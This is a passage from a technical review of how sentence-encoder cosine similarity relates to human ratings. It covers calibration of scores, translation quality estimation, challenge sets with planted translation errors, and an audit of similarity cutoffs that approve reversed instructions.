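The encoders' Spearman correlations with human ratings are high and close together, but their cosine values differ from the ratings and from one encoder to another. People rated 24.5 percent of the pairs 0.8 or higher, but with gte-base 84.5 percent of the pairs had a cosine that high. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another, or about 3.8 and 0.9 out of 5 on the original scale. Depending on the encoder, the same cosine can mean that two sentences agree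 in everything but details or that they barely share a topic.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores lie from the ratings they should match. Tacheny sorted the pairs into ten bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compared the average score in each bin with the average human rating:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average rating in bin b − average score in bin b|

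Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and N is the total number of pairs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs have cosines between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average cosine of 0.85 and an average rating of 0.45. The gap is 0.40, so this bin adds 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 to the error. If the other 400 pairs have an average cosine of 0.93 and an average rating of 0.83, they add 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, and the ECE is 0.28.

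A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not make a score useful. A score that gave every pair the average human rating would have an ECE of zero but could not distinguish similar pairs from dissimilar ones. In Tacheny's results, e5-base ranks pairs best but has the second-worst ECE, while all-mpnet has the best ECE but ranks pairs worst.

### Why cosines crowd together

People who use these encoders often notice the crowding when they try a few examples. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, karmiq compared "cat" with three other words. A multilingual E5 encoder gave "cat" and "clock" a cosine of 0.87 and a multilingual MiniLM encoder gave them 0.04, but both ranked "mouse" closest to "cat", then "house", then "clock". In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold got 0.76 from an E5 encoder for "how are you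 feeling?" and "I was born in 1933, germany". In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a user of the GTE encoder compared other texts with a sentence about a person giving their name. "My name is Edward" scored 0.84, and a string of random letters scored 0.79.

The developers of these encoders attribute the crowding to a training setting called the temperature. According to the description of *e5 small v2*, scores between 0.7 and 1.0 are "known and expected behavior" at a temperature of 0.01. In *bge-base-en* (2023), BAAI, the research institute behind the BGE encoders, attributes a range of about 0.6 to 1 to the same setting. BAAI then released version 1.5 to ease the problem. Tacheny tested that version under the name bge-base, and it still scored 41.8 percent of pairs at 0.8 or above.

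The temperature enters through InfoNCE, the training objective that ranks correct pairs above wrong ones. Let s⁺ be the cosine of a text with its correct partner, s₁, s₂, … its cosines with the wrong ones, and τ the temperature. In the form that Dinu, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Post-Training Embedding Compression via Temperature Control in Contrastive Training*, give, the loss for one text is

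loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s⁺/τ) turns this into

loss = log [ 1 + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ − s⁺)/τ) ]

The training loss depends only on the differences between cosines, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.05 becomes 5, and the correct pair gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of the wrong one. At a temperature of 0.05, the default in the software library that many other encoders come from, the same difference gives a ratio of only e, or about 2.7.

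A typical training batch has hundreds of texts. If a text has 255 wrong partners that each score 0.10 below the correct one, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 is about 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to improve. At a temperature of 0.05, the wrong partners would have to score 0.50 below the correct one for the same loss. So an encoder trained at a temperature of 0.01 can end up scoring correct pairs near 0.95 and wrong ones near 0.85.

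The loss allows such a narrow band but does not require it, since wrong partners scoring near 0 would satisfy it just as well. Dinu and colleagues trained encoders at temperatures from 0.04 to 0.4 and found no consistent relation between temperature and how widely the vectors spread. But they could not train strong models below 0.04, so their results do not cover the lower temperatures that E5 and BGE use.

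Part of the explanation may be that most encoders begin as language models. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the word vectors of language models already lie in a narrow cone. Ethayarajh passed sentences from earlier similarity datasets through BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 and computed the average cosine between randomly chosen words. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and almost 1 in the last. A cosine should therefore be compared with the average for random words. If two uses of a word have a cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than random words are.

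Training with a contrastive loss such as InfoNCE spreads the vectors out, as *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) describes, but usually not completely. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found that the average cosine between tokens is nonzero in mainstream embedding models. If training starts from a crowded space and a low temperature rewards even small gaps, the loss puts little pressure on the encoder to spread its vectors much further.

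### When crowding also damages the ranking

For GPT-2, the crowding of cosine scores distorts the ranking of sentence pairs as well as the scores themselves. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine with 18 other simple measures on 19 encoders and seven English datasets. In GPT-2, one of the 768 positions in the sentence vector accounted for 41 percent of the variance, and the average cosine between two random sentences was 0.996, so nearly all pairs had similar scores.

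Nine of the 19 encoders had this problem to some degree, and eight of the nine were language models without training for similarity. For these nine, the Spearman correlation between cosine and the human labels averaged only 0.324. Replacing cosine with a measure that compares the rank order of the values in two vectors, which limits the effect of any single very large value, raised the average by 0.053. Keeping cosine but removing the ten directions with the most variance raised it to 0.417, while removing ten random directions changed it little.

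The other ten encoders included E5-large and most of the encoders trained for similarity. Their correlation averaged 0.602, and the best alternative to cosine raised it by 0.001. E5-large can belong to this group even though E5 scores crowd between 0.7 and 1.0, because Parupudi's test is based on variance, and a component that all vectors share has none. Such a component raises every cosine by a similar amount and leaves the order mostly unchanged.

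A company that checks translations with a purpose-built sentence encoder will therefore gain little by replacing cosine with another simple formula. But Parupudi did not test cross-lingual pairs, and a shared component could differ between languages.

### Fitting cosines to human ratings

Because the cosines already ranked the pairs well, Tacheny kept the encoders unchanged and fitted a function that converts each cosine into an estimated human rating. Each encoder has its own function, fitted on the STS Benchmark's 5,749 training pairs by minimising the squared difference between the converted cosines and the ratings. Tacheny tried three kinds of function, all of which rise or stay level as the cosine rises.

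The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The parameter a stretches the encoder's narrow range of cosines, and b shifts its centre. With a = 30 and b = −27, a cosine of 0.85 becomes 0.18, 0.90 becomes 0.50 and 0.95 becomes 0.82. A perfect cosine of 1 becomes only 0.95, so the sigmoid gives the most similar pairs scores that are too low.

Beta calibration adds a third parameter so that the curve can rise at different speeds near the top and the bottom. With u = (s + 1)/2, it is

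g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + a·ln u − b·ln(1 − u))))

As the cosine approaches 1, the term −b·ln(1 − u) grows without limit, so the converted score can approach 1 too.

Isotonic regression fits the ratings as closely as possible with a step function that never decreases as cosine rises, without assuming any other shape. Suppose four pairs, in order of rising cosine, have ratings of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. The middle two ratings are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, giving 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9.

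On the test pairs, all three functions reduced every encoder's ECE to between 0.013 and 0.039, and the choice of function changed ECE by at most 0.004. Calibration also reduced the average difference between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. This difference cannot reach zero, because any two encoders disagree about which of two pairs is more similar in 8.0 to 14.8 percent of cases.

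Tacheny also tested a fixed cutoff of 0.8, counting an accepted pair as correct if people had rated it at least 0.8. With raw cosines, precision ranged from 29.0 percent for gte-base to 73.4 percent for all-mpnet. After calibration, it ranged from 78.9 to 85.9 percent across the encoders.

This gain comes entirely from moving the cutoff. At a raw cutoff of 0.8, e5-base accepted 82.6 percent of the pairs, and 29.6 percent of those were similar. It accepted nearly every similar pair, along with many others. Calibration makes the cutoff stricter. With the example sigmoid above, a calibrated score of 0.8 corresponds to a raw cosine of about 0.946, so a raw cutoff of 0.946 would accept the same pairs. The rated pairs are used to choose that cutoff. None of the sigmoid's calibrated scores on the test pairs reached 0.9, so a calibrated cutoff of 0.9 would have rejected every pair.

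### Why calibration cannot improve a ranking

A function g is strictly increasing if s₁ > s₂ always implies g(s₁) > g(s₂). Applying such a function to every score preserves their order, so the Spearman correlation and the AUC, which depend only on that order, do not change. Contrastive accuracy also stays the same, except where differences are so small that they count as ties.

Suppose an encoder gives "Der Hund biss den Mann" a cosine of 0.98 with "The man bit the dog" and 0.93 with "The hound bit the guy". Any strictly increasing function fitted to human ratings will still give the reversed translation the higher score, no matter how many ratings are used. Zaikis and colleagues tried calibrating on production translations, and the same limit applies there.

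Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing, so it can map different cosines to the same score. In Tacheny's tests, these ties changed the Spearman correlation by at most 0.0007, but they could do harm in a planted-error test. If the correct translation has a cosine of 0.88 and the corrupted one 0.87, and the regression maps both to the same score, Kalogeros and colleagues would count the tie as a failure.

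In Parupudi's experiments, isotonic calibration shrank the differences in squared error between 19 similarity measures about twentyfold, from 0.052 to 0.0025. The rank-based measures' advantage on crowded encoders was in ranking, which calibration does not affect because it changes the scores' values but not their order.

Calibration can change a ranking only by using different functions for different groups of items. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) did this for a language model that judges search results. Its calibration kept the order of documents within each query and changed only how documents from different queries compare. The Spearman correlation with human grades across all queries together rose from 0.641–0.693 to 0.753–0.830.

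Calibrating cosine scores separately for each language could help with judging translations. Suppose good and bad German translations have cosines of 0.90 and 0.80, and good and bad Chinese translations 0.75 and 0.60. Any single cutoff that accepts the good Chinese translation also accepts the bad German one. Applying a separate increasing function to each language's scores can correct this, but it cannot reverse the order of two German translations. Calibration by language may therefore improve a checker's overall results without making it better at noticing a dropped "not".

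### Ratings under other instructions

The fitted scale is specific to the ratings it was fitted to. Tacheny applied the functions fitted on the STS Benchmark to two other English datasets without refitting them. SICK-R has 9,927 sentence pairs that people rated for relatedness from 1 to 5. The scores in STR-2022 come from people picking the most and least related pairs in groups of four. Tacheny used 5,231 of its pairs.

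After calibration, the scores were too low. Their ECE was between 0.064 and 0.111 on SICK-R and between 0.079 and 0.140 on STR-2022. Calibration worsened the fit for the encoders whose raw cosines already matched the ratings well. On STR-2022, it raised the ECE of paraphrase-mpnet from 0.031 to about 0.124 but lowered that of e5-base from 0.340 to about 0.138.

Tacheny considers the instructions the most plausible explanation, because two sentences can be related without saying the same thing. "The company hired a new chief" and "The company fired its chief" are closely related but not very similar. The sentences also changed, so the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the instructions. The encoders did stay comparable with each other. The average difference between two encoders' scores fell from 0.169 to at most 0.078 on SICK-R and from 0.232 to at most 0.085 on STR-2022.

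Translation fidelity differs more from what STS ratings measure than relatedness does. Tacheny's pairs are all in English, and people rating general similarity may forgive a wrong number that makes a translation unusable. A company that wants calibrated fidelity scores would need fidelity ratings for its own languages and kinds of text.

### The missing figures for cross-encoders

No one seems to have published an ECE for a cross-encoder on the STS Benchmark or a similar set of rated sentence pairs, so it is unclear whether cross-encoders would have a lower ECE than the six bi-encoders.

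A cross-encoder's training objective gives some indication of how its scores compare with human ratings. A cross-encoder trained to predict human ratings by minimising squared error has the same target as Tacheny's fitted functions, the average rating that people would give. Its scores should fit ratings like those it trained on, but there is no reason to expect it to avoid the shift that Tacheny found under other instructions. A cross-encoder trained on yes-or-no labels has a different target, and its scores often cluster near 0 and 1. BAAI's cross-encoders for ranking search results have no fixed score range, so their raw scores need converting before they can be compared with ratings.

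The closest direct evidence comes from large language models, which also read both sentences together. *Rethinking STS and NLI in Large Language Models* (2023) had ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 rate the similarity of sentence pairs. ChatGPT's ratings correlated well with human ratings but still had a large calibration error. On three datasets, the smallest LLaMA-2 model rated 22, 5 and 0.5 percent of the pairs correctly, while its average confidence was 82, 84 and 75 percent. These figures concern a model's confidence in its own rating, which is not quite what Tacheny measured, and both models are now old. But they show that reading both sentences together does not guarantee calibrated scores.

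### Ratings of translations

On the STS pairs, much of a score's correlation with human ratings comes from separating unrelated sentences from equivalent ones. Translations include few such easy cases, and the correlations are far lower.

Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, tested a method that needs only an English encoder. They took 7,000 English sentences from Wikipedia with German machine translations, translated the German back into English with Google Translate, and computed the cosine between each original sentence and its back-translation. Professional translators had rated each German translation from 0 to 100. The Pearson correlation between the cosines and the ratings was 0.07. Three other encoders reached 0.10 to 0.11. Older measures that count shared words or characters, or the edits needed to turn one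 sentence into the other, had correlations of 0.05 to 0.08.

One reason was that the translation system sometimes copied the English sentence instead of translating it, mostly when the sentence consisted of names and titles. Google Translate then returned the sentence unchanged, so the cosine was 1. Comparing the source directly with its translation would not help, because a bi-encoder gives identical texts identical vectors.

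The round trip adds its own errors, so a low cosine can come from either translation. Some human ratings were also odd. One German output reduced a sentence about religious beliefs before 1890 to saying that "Wakan Tanka" is a "Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka", yet received an average rating of 87. Another kept the meaning of a sentence about a wrestler giving up a title but received 12.7, more than seven standard deviations below average. A few ratings that extreme can distort a Pearson correlation.

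On English–Chinese translations, the correlation was 0.25, against 0.19 for the trained baseline that the WMT organisers supplied. Crone and colleagues also cite a similar study from the same year that reported 0.95 for English–German, but they could not test their method on that study's data because the ratings were not public. The 0.25 and 0.95 may not be comparable, since correlations calculated from each translation system's average score are usually much higher than those calculated from single sentences.

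Sun and Wang (2024), in *Textual Similarity as a Key Metric in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, make the strongest case for cosine. They embedded each source and its translation with the multilingual MiniLM encoder that had separated "cat" from "clock", then compared the cosines with human ratings for 45,886 items in seven language pairs from MLQE-PE, a public dataset. The cosine had a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with the average rating, compared with 0.15 for the translation system's confidence in its output. Sun and Wang conclude that textual similarity should become a key measure in quality estimation.

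Their other results weaken this conclusion. The dataset also contains standardised ratings, which adjust for how generous each rater is and how widely each rater's scores vary. The cosine's correlation with these ratings was −0.06, and that of the system's confidence was 0.3. The 0.47 probably reflects mostly differences between languages. If translations from Sinhala have both lower cosines and lower ratings than translations into German, the pooled data will show a correlation even if the cosine cannot separate good German translations from bad ones. Raters normally work on one language pair, so adjusting for the rater removes most of this difference.

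Sun and Wang also fitted a statistical model that predicts the rating from several measures, allowing for the language pair, and then left out one measure at a time. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), for which lower is better. Leaving out the cosine raised the AIC by 849, and leaving out the system's confidence raised it by 8,786. A larger rise is usually taken to mean that the measure contributed more to the fit, so by that reading the cosine adds something beyond the other measures, but the system's confidence adds far more. Sun and Wang instead take the smaller rise as the sign of a more useful measure, and their comparison of the measures within each language pair relies on the same reversed reading.

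Repeating the analysis on 14,706 English–Chinese and English–German translations, for which only standardised ratings were available, gave a correlation of about 0.15 between the cosine and the ratings. The correlation was also about 0.15 for a simple estimate of how probable the sentence's word sequences are.

A score can correlate poorly with quality ratings and still catch changes in meaning. *Beyond BLEU* (2019), which used a similarity score to train translation systems, points out that quality ratings also reflect fluency. Crone and colleagues note that a German sentence with the wrong noun gender can translate back into perfect English, so the cosine stays high while a human rater takes points off. This disagreement is harmless to someone who cares only about fidelity, but a single correlation cannot distinguish it from a case where the cosine misses a negation.

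## Tests with deliberately planted errors

Tests with planted errors show whether a score misses changes in meaning, and which kinds it misses. They show this more directly than a correlation does, because the tester knows exactly how the corrupted copy differs from the correct translation.

Researchers call collections of such items challenge sets. An early related dataset is *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), which contains 108,463 pairs of English sentences with many words in common. Some pairs are paraphrases, while others, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", are not. The best models of the time, trained on existing datasets, classified fewer than 40 percent of the pairs correctly. Adding PAWS pairs to the training data raised this to 85 percent, but only for models that can relate distant words in a sentence.

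*DEMETR* (2022) tests translation metrics on about 31,000 altered translations into English that cover 35 linguistic phenomena. Trained metrics detected the alterations much better than metrics that count matching strings. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*, covered 68 phenomena, from changed characters to errors that require real-world knowledge to detect. They advised developers to combine metrics with different strengths and to give more weight to the source. *ACES* (2023) reported that no metric was best in every category and that two metrics based on large language models did poorly. WMT's 2025 shared task also included challenge sets.

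### An English–Greek test

Kalogeros and colleagues ran the most direct test of cosine scores on translation errors, using five multilingual bi-encoders and COMETKiwi to score the same planted errors. They started from 1,212 English sentences with professional Greek translations in FLORES+, a public collection. Two translation experts wrote corrupted copies of the Greek, each with one intended error. Both experts then checked that every copy contained that error, differed in meaning from the correct translation and still read as natural Greek. The test has 1,850 items in 15 error types, ten with 150 items each and five exploratory types with 50 or 75.

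Guessing gives a contrastive accuracy of about 50 percent. The best bi-encoder, BGE-M3, reached 89.30 percent. Multilingual MPNet reached 88.05 percent, LaBSE and Jina Embeddings v3 both 87.73 percent, and multilingual E5 81.35 percent. The cross-encoder COMETKiwi reached 94.49 percent. It failed on 102 items, about half as many as BGE-M3, which failed on 198.

The results differ greatly between error types:

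| Error type | Items | Lowest and highest bi-encoder (%) | COMETKiwi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 150 | 69.33–88.00 | 99.33 |
| Negation | 150 | 90.00–95.33 | 99.33 |
| Omission | 150 | 81.33–92.67 | 99.33 |
| Unsupported addition | 150 | 90.67–97.33 | 100.00 |
| Tense and aspect | 150 | 47.33–71.33 | 82.67 |
| Pronoun and coreference | 75 | 40.00–61.33 | 89.33 |
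| Discourse connective ("because", "although") | 75 | 48.00–98.67 | 93.33 |
| Number | 150 | 96.67–99.33 | 89.33 |
| Date and time | 75 | 93.33–100.00 | 72.00 |

All five bi-encoders got at least 90 percent of the negation items right, so negation was not a particular weakness, despite what the toy encoder that averages word vectors would suggest. Reversed roles were harder, as the theory predicts, but even the weakest encoder did better than guessing.

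Tense and pronouns were much harder. E5 got 71 of the 150 tense items right and LaBSE got 30 of the 75 pronoun items right, both close to the half expected by chance. Kalogeros and colleagues suggest that such errors can make a translation wrong while leaving its vocabulary and topic almost unchanged. In Greek, changing only the verb form can turn a finished event into an ongoing one.

Accuracy on the connective items depends heavily on the encoder. E5 got 48.00 percent right and LaBSE 98.67 percent, although both reduce a sentence to one vector. Kalogeros and colleagues suggest that LaBSE's training on matching translations may preserve relations between clauses better, but caution that results from one category do not establish that the model understands discourse in general.

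COMETKiwi beat every bi-encoder on roles, negation, omissions, additions, tense and pronouns. It got 149 out of 150 answers right on roles, which fits the idea that attention between the two texts helps to check who did what. But COMETKiwi was also trained on human ratings of translations, and these bi-encoders were not, so attention between the texts may not be the only reason for its lead.

### Where the bi-encoders did better

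On numbers, COMETKiwi got 16 of 150 items wrong, while the five bi-encoders got between 1 and 5 wrong. On dates and times, COMETKiwi got 21 of 75 wrong, while BGE-M3 got none wrong and the weakest bi-encoder got 5 wrong.

COMETKiwi's scores also drop only slightly for these errors. A reversed role lowered the score by 0.156 on average, a wrong number by 0.015 and a wrong date by 0.003, so a translation with the wrong year can score almost as well as the correct one.

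*Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) notes that COMET metrics are known to struggle with numbers and named entities, citing Amrhein and Sennrich (2022). The Greek results show the same weakness with numbers but not with names, where COMETKiwi reached 98.67 percent. Kalogeros and colleagues do not explain the weakness with numbers and dates. Perhaps the rated translations in COMETKiwi's training data contained few such errors, so training would have done little to teach it to compare dates.

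Combining the two methods could help. Using BGE-M3 for the number and date items and COMETKiwi for the rest would get 1,780 of the 1,850 items right, or 96.2 percent. In practice, the type of error is not known in advance, so translations could not be divided between the methods this way. A simple program that compares the digits in the two texts could catch some of the number and date errors, if it handled numbers written as words and different date formats.

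The test measures how often a score misses an error, but not how often it marks down a good translation. COMETKiwi caught all 150 unsupported additions, but the same sensitivity may lead it to mark down good translations. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* reports that COMETKiwi scored Google Translate highest and the official translation lowest, which did not match the human rankings. The paper suggests that a few explanations added to the official version to help international readers may account for part of its low score.

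The Greek study has other limits. Some source sentences appear in several items, so the 1,850 results are not fully independent. The sentences are mostly informational prose from Wikimedia sites. The experts doubted 18 of the original Greek translations but left them unchanged. The exploratory types contain few items, so a single item in the date category changes that category's score by 1.33 percentage points.

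### Other languages and longer texts

Bi-encoders rank differently in other tests of the same kind. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) uses German and French news sentences. For each correct translation, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote four distractors that look similar but mean something else. In one, a German party "refuses" its election programme instead of adopting it. The encoder succeeds if the correct translation scores above all four distractors, so random guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

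*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 275 languages by planting the errors in English. Software turns an English sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element, and generates a new sentence from the changed graph. For example, "The doctor believes the treatment works" becomes "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The encoder then compares both English sentences with a translation of the original in another language. This requires no new writing in that language, so the method works for any language that has texts translated into or from English.

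Five bi-encoders appear in the Greek test and at least one of the others:

| Bi-encoder | English–Greek, 15 error types (%) | German–French, four distractors (%) | 200 languages, four kinds of edit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 89.30 | not tested | 88.7 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 88.05 | 91.63 | 75.0 |
| LaBSE | 87.73 | 94.43 | 89.6 |
| Jina Embeddings v3 | 87.73 | not tested | 76.2 |
| Multilingual E5 (large) | 81.35 | 91.21 | 89.0 |

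E5 ranks last in Greek but near the top across 200 languages, while MPNet ranks second in Greek and last across the 200. MPNet's developers designed it for about 50 languages, so its low average across 200 is unsurprising. Part of E5's weakness in Greek comes from planted errors in tense, pronouns and connectives, which the 200-language test does not cover. Without those three error types, E5's accuracy in Greek would be 88 percent, still the lowest of the five. A company that chooses an encoder from a single published test could easily pick one that does poorly in its own languages.

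The 200-language test used four kinds of edit: adding a negation, swapping roles, replacing a word with its opposite, and replacing a word with a more general one ("penguin" with "bird"). Negation was the easiest on average, which is consistent with the high scores for negation in Greek. The other three were about equally hard. Using a larger model did not help much. An 8-billion-parameter encoder from Alibaba's Qwen3 family averaged 80.1 percent over three datasets, while the far smaller LaBSE averaged 87.9 percent.

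Accuracy was higher for languages with more text in a widely used training collection (Spearman correlation 0.766). In one dataset, average accuracy was also 16 percent lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. This would be expected if each added sentence dilutes the effect of a single error on the vector.

These scores may be somewhat inflated. The software rewrites the whole English sentence from the graph, so the corrupted version can differ from the original in more than the planted error. In one swapped-role item, a sentence about an effect that tidal forces would cause became one in which "the tide looks at" effects. An encoder can give that sentence a low score because it is odd, even if it does not detect the swapped roles. Michail, Psychias and colleagues accept such items as valid tests because the meaning did change.

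In the German–French test, replacing a proper noun lowered the cosine more than replacing any other kind of word. This matches the Greek results, in which the bi-encoders were correct on 93 to 99 percent of the items with a wrong name. Michail, Clematide and Sennrich also translated every text into English before encoding it, which lowered LaBSE's result from 94.43 to 91.81 percent. In most of the failures this caused, the translation had replaced specific terms with broader English words, making the correct text harder to distinguish from the distractors. Methods that compare a source with a back-translation risk losing detail in the same way.

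### Judging one translation alone

Ranking a correct translation above its corrupted copy is easier than judging one translation alone, because the cosine similarity also depends on sentence length, topic and how well the encoder handles the language. These factors affect both versions almost equally, so they mostly cancel out when a test compares the two, but not when a checker compares one score with a fixed cutoff.

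A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the cosines of correct translations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an error always lowers the cosine by the same margin m. Every corrupted copy then scores below its own original, so contrastive accuracy is 100 percent. The AUC, by contrast, mostly compares translations of different sources. The difference between their scores has mean m and standard deviation σ√2, so

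AUC = Φ(m / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

BGE-M3's mean margin in the Greek test was 0.0271. Kalogeros and colleagues do not report the standard deviation (σ) of the cosines of correct translations, but the AUC would be Φ(0.38), or 0.65, if σ were 0.05, and 0.83 if σ were 0.02. For tense errors, where BGE-M3's mean margin was 0.0032, the AUC would be 0.52 with the larger σ and 0.55 with the smaller one, barely better than guessing.

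The best cutoff in this model is halfway between the average cosines of the correct and corrupted translations. With m = 0.0271 and σ = 0.05, it classifies 61 percent of each group correctly. If 10 of every 100 translations contain an error, the cutoff would reject about 6 of those 10 and about 35 of the 90 good ones, so roughly six of every seven rejected translations would be correct.

For many items, the margin between the correct and corrupted versions is smaller than the mean. The median margin was 0.0155 for BGE-M3 and 0.0053 for E5. If a system rounds E5 cosines to two decimal places, the two versions will often have the same score.

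MPNet had a larger mean margin than BGE-M3, 0.0387 against 0.0271, but lower accuracy, so a larger margin does not necessarily mean a better encoder. MPNet's cosines may be more spread out, which would widen the differences from one sentence to another as well as those between a translation and its corrupted copy. How well a cutoff works depends on the margin relative to that spread, which published challenge sets rarely report. Michail, Psychias and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not test whether the scores are calibrated.

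### How shared words distort a test

The wording of test items can also produce misleading results. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder. The original was a 44-word sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" for university grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

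The number of added words may explain the difference, since "very well" adds two and "not" adds one. The toy encoder, whose word vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, would give 0.98 for the sentence with two new words and 0.99 for the one with a single new word. It does not represent the meaning of "not", but it ranks the two sentences in the same order as SONAR. One example chosen to make a point cannot show how often this happens.

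*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an August 2026 audit by Scott Frias, examines software that treats two texts as equivalent when their cosine similarity passes a cutoff. Frias points out that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by replacing most of the words. A reversal therefore often shares a larger share of its words with the original than a faithful restatement does.

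Frias measures overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both texts together. For the instruction "Delete the old log files every night", the reversal "Keep the old log files every night" shares six of eight distinct words, so the index is 0.75. The faithful rewrite "Each evening, purge the outdated logs" shares only "the", one of twelve words, so the index is 0.08. In Frias's material, natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and faithful rewrites about 0.06.

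A tester who writes examples naturally will therefore compare reversals with high word overlap against rewrites with low overlap. When Frias simulated such a test with nine encoder configurations on two tasks, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations and at most 0.04 in the rest. An AUC of 0 means that every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewrite. The test could not separate the encoders' response to meaning from their response to shared words, so these scores do not show that the encoders get meaning backwards.

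Frias nearly published a mistaken conclusion because an early analysis did not control for overlap with the original statements. In all 180 comparisons, reversing a statement moved its embedding less than restating it did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But the reversals had high overlap and the restatements had low overlap. When Frias compared texts with the same overlap, reversals usually moved the embedding more.

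### A balanced design

To separate meaning from wording, Frias used a 2 × 2 design. Each original text, called an anchor, has four variants, which either keep or reverse its meaning and do so in either close or different wording. For the instruction about log files, the four could be:

| | Close wording (Jaccard 0.75) | Different wording (Jaccard 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Delete the old log files each night | Each evening, purge the outdated logs |
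| Opposite meaning | Keep the old log files every night | Each evening, preserve the outdated logs |

The naive test compares the bottom left cell with the top right one, so meaning and wording change together. The balanced test compares the two cells within a column, which have the same overlap but opposite meanings. PAWS covers only the left column, because all its pairs have high overlap.

Frias built 10 anchors for each of two tasks, for a total of 80 pairs. The tasks are to decide whether two hypotheses are really different and whether a rewritten instruction still contains the original constraint. Frias generated the pairs with a language model and balanced their overlap without running any encoder, so that the choice of examples could not favour one encoder over another.

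As a check on the method, Frias first tested whether cosine similarity could separate close wording from different wording when the meaning stayed the same. It did so almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.975 and 1.000 for every configuration. When the overlap in wording stayed the same and only the meaning varied, the AUC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, so the best configurations could detect many reversals, while the worst did no better than guessing.

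The strongest encoders did even better when the comparison was limited to complete reversals and paraphrases that both had an overlap of about 0.72. The two best reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90 across the two tasks, which is good evidence that a single vector can represent a reversal. But the same encoders failed the naive test because their cosines depend even more on wording, and everyday texts resemble the naive test more than the balanced one.

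The Greek test avoids the problem within each item, because the correct translation and its corrupted copy share nearly all their words. Its results would probably be worse if it compared a free but faithful translation with a literal but wrong one. Frias's figures do not transfer directly to this case, because all of Frias's pairs are in English, while a source and its translation share few words apart from names and numbers. Still, a literal translation may match its source word for word even when it gets the meaning wrong, and an encoder that rewards such matches would make a similar mistake. Methods that compare a translation with a reference, or a source with its back-translation, work within one language, so shared words can mislead them directly.

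### Fixed cutoffs and failed repairs

Frias also used balanced accuracy to measure how well common cutoffs separate pairs of texts with the same meaning from pairs with opposite meanings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of same-meaning pairs that a cutoff accepts and the share of opposite-meaning pairs that it rejects. If a cutoff accepts 9 of 10 same-meaning pairs but rejects only 2 of 10 opposite-meaning pairs, its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.55, compared with 0.5 for accepting every pair.

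Frias took five cutoffs from existing software and published recommendations: 0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. Across the 90 combinations of cutoff, encoder configuration and task, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. In the one deployed system Frias audited, a check of this kind missed every planted change of meaning.

Choosing a better cutoff helps only a little. The best cutoffs for pairs with close wording and pairs with different wording differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. The median is about ten times BGE-M3's mean margin in the Greek test, though the texts and languages are different. Using one cutoff for both kinds of pair lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15 compared with using the best cutoff for each.

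Frias then tried to repair such checks and tested each repair on two sets of rewritten instructions. A separate session, with no access to Frias's other texts or code, wrote the second set. Switching to the encoder that did best in the balanced test did not help. A formula that combined cosine with lexical overlap scored 0.750 on the first set but 0.533 on the second. Faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so the relation between wording and meaning that had helped the formula no longer held.

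The most relevant repair here replaced the cosine with a cross-encoder for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The cross-encoder's AUC was 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second, so reading both texts together was not enough to make its judgments reliable on new material.

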